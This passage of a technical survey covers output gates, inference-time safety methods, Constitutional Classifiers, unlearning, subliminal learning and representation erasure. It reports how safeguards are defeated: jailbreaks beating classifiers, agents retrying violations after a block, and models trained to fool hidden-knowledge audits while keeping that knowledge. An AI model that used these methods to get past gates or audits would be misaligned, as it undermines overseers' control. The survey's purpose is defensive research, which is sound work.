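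Longer runs make the target stricter. If an agent may propose up to 20 actions and the developer wants at most a 5% chance that any violation gets through, the developer can simply set the miss rate for each action at 5%/20 = 0.25%, which requires at least 399 examples. The developer can instead calibrate on whole runs, using the lowest score of any violation in each run. Then 19 runs can be enough, but future runs as a whole must resemble the calibration runs.

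### Users who adapt

The ranking argument assumes that new violations are exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases together is equally likely. This assumption can fail if the kind of violation changes, but not if violations only become more or less common, because the certificate concerns only violating outputs.

Users who want a forbidden answer have a reason to cause such a change. They can see which requests fail, try others and share the ones that succeed. Later violations therefore tend to score lower than the examples the developer collected. More examples from the old population would make the threshold more precise but would not adapt it to the new one.

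Ray tested how sensitive judges are to one small change, chosen in advance, in the text they read. The change did not affect the correct label. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. For the other three, the data were too uncertain to establish an increase.

A developer can allow for such changes by proving a limit η on how much any permitted change can raise the miss rate, then calibrating to τ − η. With a 5% target and a limit of 3 percentage points, the developer calibrates to 2%, which needs at least 49 examples and usually causes more false blocks. With a limit of 5 points or more, no positive target remains and the gate has to block everything. The increases of at least 20 points came from a single change that nobody had optimised against each judge, so the worst case is probably larger. Testing covers only the changes that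 somebody tried, so it can't establish η.

### Agents that respond to a block

An agent can invalidate the certificate even if nobody is trying to get past the gate. When the gate blocks an action, the agent may give up, choose a safe alternative or propose a different violation. If the developer collected the calibration examples without a gate, they include none of the proposals that follow a block.

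Ray illustrates this with a model of an agent that gets one retry. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score and 60% a low one. High-scoring proposals are violations 80% of the time, and low-scoring ones 20%. The run ends if the gate allows the first proposal. Otherwise the agent tries once more, and the judge gives every retry the same low score. But a retry is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked high-scoring proposal, and only 2% after a blocked low-scoring one.

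A gate that remembers the original score can use this difference:

| Gate | Runs with a violation | Acceptable proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: blocks every first proposal, and retries after a high score | 1.2% | 0.72 |
| Lenient: blocks high-scoring first proposals and their retries | 12% | 0.24 |
| Strict in 65% of runs, lenient in 35% | 5% | 0.55 |

A gate that uses only the current score and whether the proposal is a retry can't distinguish the two kinds of retry. To keep violations to 5% of runs, it has to block 0.86 acceptable proposals per run. The Neyman–Pearson limit on a single decision still holds, but the gate's history adds information that a test on isolated proposals would not reveal.

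Ray proves that recordings of ungated runs and the judge's error rates aren't enough, in general, to determine how well the gated system will work. Two agents can behave identically without a gate and differ only after a block, when one stops safely and the other tries another violation.

In 389 paired tests of an attacked agent, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. With a more permissive 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ray attributes the new successes to changes in the agent's behaviour after a block. Recalibrating on runs with the gate in place would bring the calibration examples closer to actual use, but each new threshold can change the agent's behaviour again.

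### InferenceGuard: searching for a response within a budget

A gate that only blocks leaves the user without an answer. Some methods instead change how a frozen model selects its words, making an acceptable answer more likely. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, InferenceGuard.

InferenceGuard relies on a cost model that assigns a safety cost to each step of a response, and it gives the response a total budget d. It keeps track of the remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes at each step according to

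new z = (z − cost) / γ,

where γ is a discount factor that can give later costs less weight. If γ is 1 and the budget is 10, a response that has incurred costs of 4 and 5 has 1 left. The method also scores how well a response does its task, and treats this score as infinitely bad once the budget runs out.

The guarantee holds because the penalty for exhausting the budget is infinite. Any way of generating text that has a positive probability of exhausting the budget therefore has an infinite expected penalty. If the best way of generating text has a finite expected penalty, it must stay within the budget with probability one, which is what "almost surely" means in the title.

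The theorem needs several conditions:

- The safety costs are never negative, so a response can't earn back budget that it has spent.
- At least one way of generating a response has a finite expected penalty.
- The system uses the best way of generating text, which a practical search may not find.

"Safe" means only that the cost model scores the response as within the budget. If the budget is 10 and the cost model gives a harmful response a cost of 2, that response counts as safe. The cost model is another fallible judge, and the theorem doesn't cover how often it misses harmful responses.

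In practice, InferenceGuard replaces the infinite penalty with a large number. It samples several blocks of text, keeps the most promising ones and repeats until the responses are complete. In one version, a small network uses the frozen model's activations to predict how useful the finished response will be and whether it will stay within the budget. Customers of a closed model could not use that version because they don't have access to the activations.

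In a test by Ji and colleagues with a budget of 10, the method kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The Alpaca-7B result shows that the practical search doesn't always meet the guarantee proved for the ideal search. Both percentages are based on the cost model's own scores, so they measure how often responses score within budget, not how often they are harmless. Ji and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds when users deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards.

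### Conformal posterior sampling

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, change the sampling and calibrate it at the same time to limit false claims. Earlier conformal methods generated a complete answer and then deleted the doubtful claims, which can remove a step that the rest of a mathematical argument needs.

The newer method scores each claim in an answer between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores. Claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give the answer a total score S of about 0.68. The method then samples only from the answers that reach a threshold:

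p_τ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) if S(y | x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here τ is a threshold on the total score, x is the prompt, y is an answer, and p(y | x) is the frozen model's probability of writing it. Answers that pass keep their relative probabilities, so the method doesn't favour odd answers just because they score high.

Some prompts may have no answer that passes. The method therefore adds the option of abstaining, which always passes and has a small probability β before the threshold applies. If a share Z of the model's answers pass, the probability of abstaining becomes

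β / (β + (1 − β) · Z).

With β = 5%, the system abstains 21% of the time when 20% of the answers pass, 84% of the time when 1% pass, and always when none do.

Calibration picks the threshold using a set of prompts whose sampled answers have been checked for errors. In the idealised version, with n prompts, the estimated error rate plus a safety margin of 1/(β · (n + 1)) must be at most the permitted error rate α. If β and α are both 5%, no threshold can qualify with fewer than 399 prompts. The practical version replaces the unknown share Z with an estimate from several sampled answers per prompt. Its guarantee covers sampling from this finite set of answers, which differs less from the model's full distribution as more answers are sampled.

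In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, the method kept errors near the chosen level and produced more useful answers than the method that deletes claims. The tests don't show how well it would prevent misuse. Its guarantee would be hard to use for that purpose because it limits the share of all responses that are bad, whereas the conformal gate limits the share of violations that get through. If only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a system with no safeguard already meets a 5% limit on harmful responses. To limit harmful responses to 20 in a million with β = 5%, the idealised rule would need about a million calibration prompts.

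The guarantee also assumes that new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. A user who searches for prompts on which the scores are wrong breaks this assumption, just as an adaptive user does with a gate.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested judge-based gates for its Claude models at large scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts obtaining controlled chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate examples of permitted and restricted content, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

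The 2025 system has one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response once the estimate passes a threshold. A user can therefore see the beginning of a response before the gate blocks the rest.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system, and the best results come from different versions. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours searching a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. They found none, but the prototype refused far more requests than later versions. A later version refused over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage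 points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* mainly by giving the judge better information and running the full classifier less often. Their exchange classifier reads each response together with the prompt, because a response that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. This increased compute use by half, so they added a lightweight screening stage that sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

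In the final version, the screening stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations that estimates whether an exchange is harmful. The model already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

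The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable because an alarm leads only to a closer check, and the system refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passes on. Combining the probe and the classifier works well partly because their errors are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

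Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Cost is relative to their version of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
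| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. It refused 0.05% of queries in a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes justified refusals, so the system refused at most 500 queries in a million by mistake, compared with 4,995 in the example at the start of this section. The drop from the earlier 0.38% overstates the effect of the new design, because the 2026 version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

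The evidence on misses is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the rate for the oldest system in the table, they would have expected 3.7, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming independent attempts. No tester found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The paid testers hadn't found one for the system with a small and a large classifier either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

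Adversarial testing of this kind addresses the weakness of conformal certificates, because the testers adapt to the gate. But it doesn't give an upper limit on the miss rate. The developer learns how much effort some skilled people needed to get past the gate, and someone with more time or better tools may still succeed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei discusses safeguards for more capable models. According to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The six weeks in that headline refer to a separate decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training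 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

A classifier that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one even if its error rates stay the same, because each harmful answer it misses may do more harm. If a miss becomes ten times as harmful, the developer has to cut the miss rate from 2% to 0.2% to keep the expected harm constant. With the three-score judge from earlier in this section, that would mean blocking about 90% of acceptable outputs, so the developer would need a better judge before releasing a useful model.

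## What stays in the model, and what removing it would take

A frozen model's activations may still reveal an applicant's race after the equalized-odds correction, or may still contain knowledge that an output gate blocks. How much this matters depends on what people outside the system can see.

### What one corrected output can reveal

Someone who sees only the corrected decision can't learn more about A than that decision carries, whatever the activations contain. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. If g is any calculation that uses only the decision Ỹ, possibly with coin tosses, then

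I(A; g(Ỹ)) ≤ I(A; Ỹ),

where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Equalized odds sets a further limit by making Ỹ independent of A given Y. The corrected decision is then related to an applicant's group only through the true outcome, so the same inequality gives I(A; Ỹ) ≤ I(A; Y), meaning that the decision contains no more information about the group than the true outcome does.

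In the lending example, 80% of the women and 50% of the men would repay. Guessing "woman" for applicants who would repay and "man" for those who would default would be right 65% of the time. The bank originally approved 76% of the women and 35% of the men, so guessing "woman" for approvals and "man" for rejections was right 70.5% of the time. After the score-based correction, the bank approves 80% of the women and 65% of the men, and the same guess from its decisions is right only 57.5% of the time.

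*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "imputation" for this kind of inference from a permitted outcome to a sensitive attribute. When repayment rates differ between groups, any useful decision that satisfies equalized odds allows some imputation.

The inequality also applies to a gate. If the gate replaces a blocked answer with a fixed refusal, the user learns only that the judge's score reached the threshold.

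### Two outputs that reveal the group together

The argument covers one output at a time. Suppose that a system produces two yes/no outputs. U is a fair coin toss, and V is a copy of U that the system flips when A = 1:

| Outputs (U, V) | Probability if A = 0 | Probability if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

U and V each equal 1 with probability 1/2 in both groups, so an auditor who checks either output alone finds it independent of A. But anyone who sees both can tell the group with certainty, because the outputs differ exactly when A = 1. The data-processing inequality still holds for the pair, but the pair carries all the information about A.

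When a company corrects several tasks from one model separately, the combination of decisions can still depend on the group. This could happen to a lender that equalises its loan approvals and then its credit-limit increases. The lender could prevent this by treating each combination as a single label and constraining the combinations directly. But ten yes/no tasks have 1,024 combinations, so the multi-class version of the Hardt correction would have to set about 2.1 million probabilities for two groups.

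Small permitted gaps between groups also add up across outputs, just as many weakly informative features together reveal a person's group. If each of 1,000 independent outputs is positive for 52.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, the best guess of a person's group from all 1,000 outputs is right 94% of the time.

Someone who sees a score next to the corrected decision can sometimes infer the applicant's group. If the bank approves men above 600 and women above 640, an approved applicant with a score of 620 must be a man. The correction creates this leak, since neither threshold uses anything from the model's activations.

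Free text and embeddings offer many more combinations, since a text is a long series of word choices and an embedding summarises a text or image as a list of often hundreds of numbers for use in other tasks. Each word or number can look unrelated to A even when the whole reveals it. A rule that text must reveal nothing about A is an information-flow policy. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) explains that such policies concern sets of runs, not any single run.

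### What unlearning leaves in the weights

People can also reach what a model contains by training it further, if its weights are public or its provider sells fine-tuning. Research on machine unlearning, which trains a model further so that it stops producing certain knowledge, shows how much they may find. Unlearning is more demanding than post-processing because it changes the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, notes that methods that act only while the model is running may suppress an output but leave the representation behind it intact.

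*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. For example, if a method has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the weights afterwards should not depend on which year is correct. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero.

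Nobody can directly compute how much information a model retains after unlearning, so researchers test for it with facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and ask about the remaining fifth. The retraining can't teach the model those facts, so a correct answer suggests that it still held the information.

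They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, at strengths that lowered its accuracy on other material by at most 5%. On facts from its original training, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never unlearned anything. That figure includes lucky guesses, since random answers to four-option questions are right a quarter of the time. They also strengthened the method they examined most closely until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still restored most of the lost facts.

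Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept accuracy after retraining below 35% of the original model's. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

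Failing to recover the facts does not prove that they are gone, because the model might store each fact in a different place, so that retraining on some would not recover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it does not suit a skill such as programming.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 public models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. They asked questions that alluded to an author and kept those where the model did not name the author. They then translated activations from the middle and later layers into ranked lists of words and checked whether part of the name was in the top ten. In 85% of the models, the name appeared more often than in a model that had never learned about those authors, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. Models learn about these authors through fine-tuning,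 and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned this way should be easier to remove.

On a scale where 0 is a model that never learned the facts and 1 is the model before unlearning, the median score was 0.69 overall, but 0 for one unlearning method and 1 for another. Models with higher scores tended to recover more knowledge, and sooner, after further training. The score did not predict which facts would return.

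### Matching outputs exactly is still not enough

These failures might come from poor unlearning methods. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the ideal case. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

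The bilingual model and the English-only model now behaved almost identically, but the bilingual one relearned Korean much faster when trained on Korean text. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern held for multiplication and division.

Models with very different hidden abilities can therefore produce nearly identical outputs. An auditor who compared the first two models' answers would have found almost no difference.

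### Subliminal learning

Outputs can also carry a trait that no reader can see in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
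3. They fine-tune a student model, usually a copy of the same original model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, without ever having shown it the instruction about cats.

After training on the teacher's numbers, the student often names cats more than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A filter that checks each answer for cats would pass all the training data, because the trait is spread across thousands of small differences in the numbers the teacher picks.

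Subliminal learning depends heavily on the conditions. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, training raised the share of answers that named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share was only 12.9% without the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that the student model had seen in training. The effect also depended on LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. It was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. They therefore consider subliminal learning a fragile way to pass on a trait.

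Other experiments in 2026 found the effect in more settings:

- *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new tasks, after both fixed rules and a language-model judge had filtered the data. In the summarising task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did.
- *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Two of five traits passed strongly, two weakly and one not at all.
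- *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found it in models that process images, and it grew stronger with more training data.

Testing the student only for the teacher's exact trait can miss a change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much the probability of each of 30 possible answers grew. In 75% of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer grew more than that of the teacher's own trait. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

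Zhao and Zhong also used LoRA, as did *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, so their results don't contradict Nief and colleagues. The effect's implications for commercial models are unclear because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them. Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and the paraphrase study leaves open whether safety-relevant traits would spread through ordinary text in the same way.

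The experiments are still a warning for developers who train new models on a gated model's outputs, because a gate that checks each output separately can't rule out a pattern that exists only across thousands of them.

### Changing the model instead of its outputs

A developer with access to the model can try to remove the information itself. The main approaches differ in what they change and in how much anyone has proved about them:

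| Intervention | What the developer changes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representation | The model's training | Every output is independent of A, but only if the activations are |
| LEACE | The activations, by one fixed formula | No linear classifier beats a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula |
| Affine concept editing | The activations at every layer, while the model runs | Nothing formal about decisions, but smaller gaps in tests |
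| Distillation after unlearning | All the weights, by training another model | Nothing formal, but slower relearning in tests |

#### Learned fair representations

Learning a fair representation means training a model so that its activations contain as little information about A as possible. One approach is adversarial training against a second model that is trained to predict A from the activations.

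If the activations were fully independent of A, then by the data-processing inequality, every output the system computes from them would also be independent of A, alone or in combination. Correcting single outputs cannot guarantee this. In practice, adversarial training shows only that one particular adversary failed to recover A, and He and colleagues note that earlier work recovered attributes after adversarial removal.

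Making the activations fully independent of A also forces demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when repayment rates differ between groups. A developer who wants equalized odds should instead make the activations independent of A among people with the same outcome. Any decision based on those activations, and any combination of such decisions, would then satisfy equalized odds.

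#### LEACE: a guarantee against linear classifiers

*LEACE* (2023) describes a formula for editing an existing model's activations. It proves that a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same in every group. One direction has a short proof. For any of the usual convex loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average activations. So if the groups share the same averages, giving everyone the same prediction can do at least as well.

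LEACE makes the groups' average activations equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with A, and reverses the rescaling. For two groups, it removes only one direction.

Suppose U and V from the two-output example are a model's only activations. Each averages one half in both groups, so LEACE changes nothing, and no linear classifier can predict the group better than chance. But a classifier that checks whether U and V differ still identifies the group every time.

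Real embeddings behave similarly. He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide. They measured leakage as the probability that a classifier ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, where 0.5 is chance. On new images, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, but small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

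The LEACE paper also tested how erasure affects fairness in a model that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. This undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though the edited activations still met the linear guarantee.

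#### Erasing only what the task does not reveal

He and colleagues prove that the conflict for fair representations also applies to linear erasers. In the lending example, suppose that a score averages 0.8 for repayers and 0.4 for defaulters in both groups. Women then average 0.72 and men 0.60, only because more women repay. LEACE requires these averages to be equal. Any useful linear score must then differ between women and men with the same outcome, for instance by being lower for women who would repay than for men who would.

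They therefore removed only the differences between groups that remain among cases with the same outcome, which they describe as the counterpart for representations of equalized odds. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

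| | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The figures are again ranking probabilities. The new target kept most of the task performance that LEACE lost and hid the tube about as well. Neither method hid it well from neural networks. On the photographs, where most tasks and attributes were only weakly related, the new target made less difference, and its advantage was not statistically significant across all pairs.

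#### Editing a hiring model's activations

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared editing a model's internals with giving it written instructions. They had language models decide which applicants to interview, using CVs that were identical except for signs of race and gender. Each model also received one of four instructions not to discriminate.

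The instructions worked with short, simple prompts. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and found no mention of either in its explanations.

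For the open models they turned to affine concept editing. They first found a direction u in the activations that separates the two groups, by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's and rescaling. At each layer and each word, they then replaced the activations v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the groups. If White applicants average 3 along the direction and Black applicants average 1, the edit moves everyone to 2.

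The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using separate, artificial examples. Three of the four models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the fourth lost 3.7.

This is good evidence that an internal edit can be more reliable than a prompt. It does not show that the models no longer represented race, and Karvonen and Marks did not try to show this. Their test differs from equalized odds because it compares identical CVs, so error rates could still differ between groups whose real CVs differ. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its CV screening left out detailed job descriptions. Customers of closed models can't use the method.

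#### Training another model on the suppressed one

The approach behind Lee and colleagues' third model, which started from random weights, may offer a more thorough remedy. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then uses distillation, which means training a new model to copy the suppressed model's outputs. In the language and arithmetic tests, the new models relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

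Training a new model from the beginning is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They shrink the suppressed model's weights, add random noise and train the result on the suppressed model's outputs:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · noise.

The setting α controls how much of the old model remains, and β controls the size of the noise. More damage made relearning slower but required more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

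The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied the method to a realistic model, Gemma 2 2B, and tested it on hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but it scored 4.88 points lower on MMLU, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to repairing the model with far less text than it was originally trained on.

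Distillation seems to have opposite effects in these experiments and in subliminal learning, where a student picks up a trait that its training data does not show. The starting weights probably explain much of the difference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, while Lee and colleagues' most robust students started from random weights. A student that starts as a partly damaged copy of its teacher falls between these two cases.

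Different starting weights are only a partial safeguard, because the same paper reports that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of topics. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) also cites evidence that ordinary text can carry a trait between different architectures. A developer who distils a suppressed model should therefore test the student for the unwanted trait or skill, even if the teacher never displayed it.

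### Reasons to leave the information in

Removing information can damage whatever depends on it. One experiment in the LEACE paper erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. The smallest LLaMA model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. Grammar is an extreme case, because a language model uses it all the time. The chest X-rays are closer to a practical case. After LEACE was applied, a linear classifier lost much of its ability to detect a collapsed lung, mostly because the erasure hid an association that the diagnosis itself reveals.

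A developer also can't easily confirm that removal worked. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every possible classifier and keep the rest of the data useful, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, where no feasible test would detect it.

Simpler audits can give false assurance. In the X-ray study, a classifier given both the edited embeddings and the diagnosis could still detect the tube, but two simpler audits suggested that the embeddings leaked nothing beyond the diagnosis. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the mathematics requires. A stronger classifier given only the edited embeddings scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues found that one published method for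 protecting medical embeddings made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

An audit can also stop working once developers train against it. Song and colleagues trained models to lower their own audit score for hidden knowledge. The scores fell, but the models recovered more of the knowledge after further training than before. The training hid the knowledge from the audit without deleting it. Song and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such audits separate from training.

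Some safeguards need the information that removal would destroy. The Hardt correction uses each applicant's group, and Xian and colleagues' version for closed language models uses the model's guess of that group. Even He and colleagues' eraser needs examples labelled with both the diagnosis and the attribute. Safety gates can depend on such information too. In Anthropic's latest classifier system, the stage that uses the least compute reads the guarded model's activations to recognise harmful exchanges, so training that removed the model's representation of harmful requests could make those requests harder to catch.
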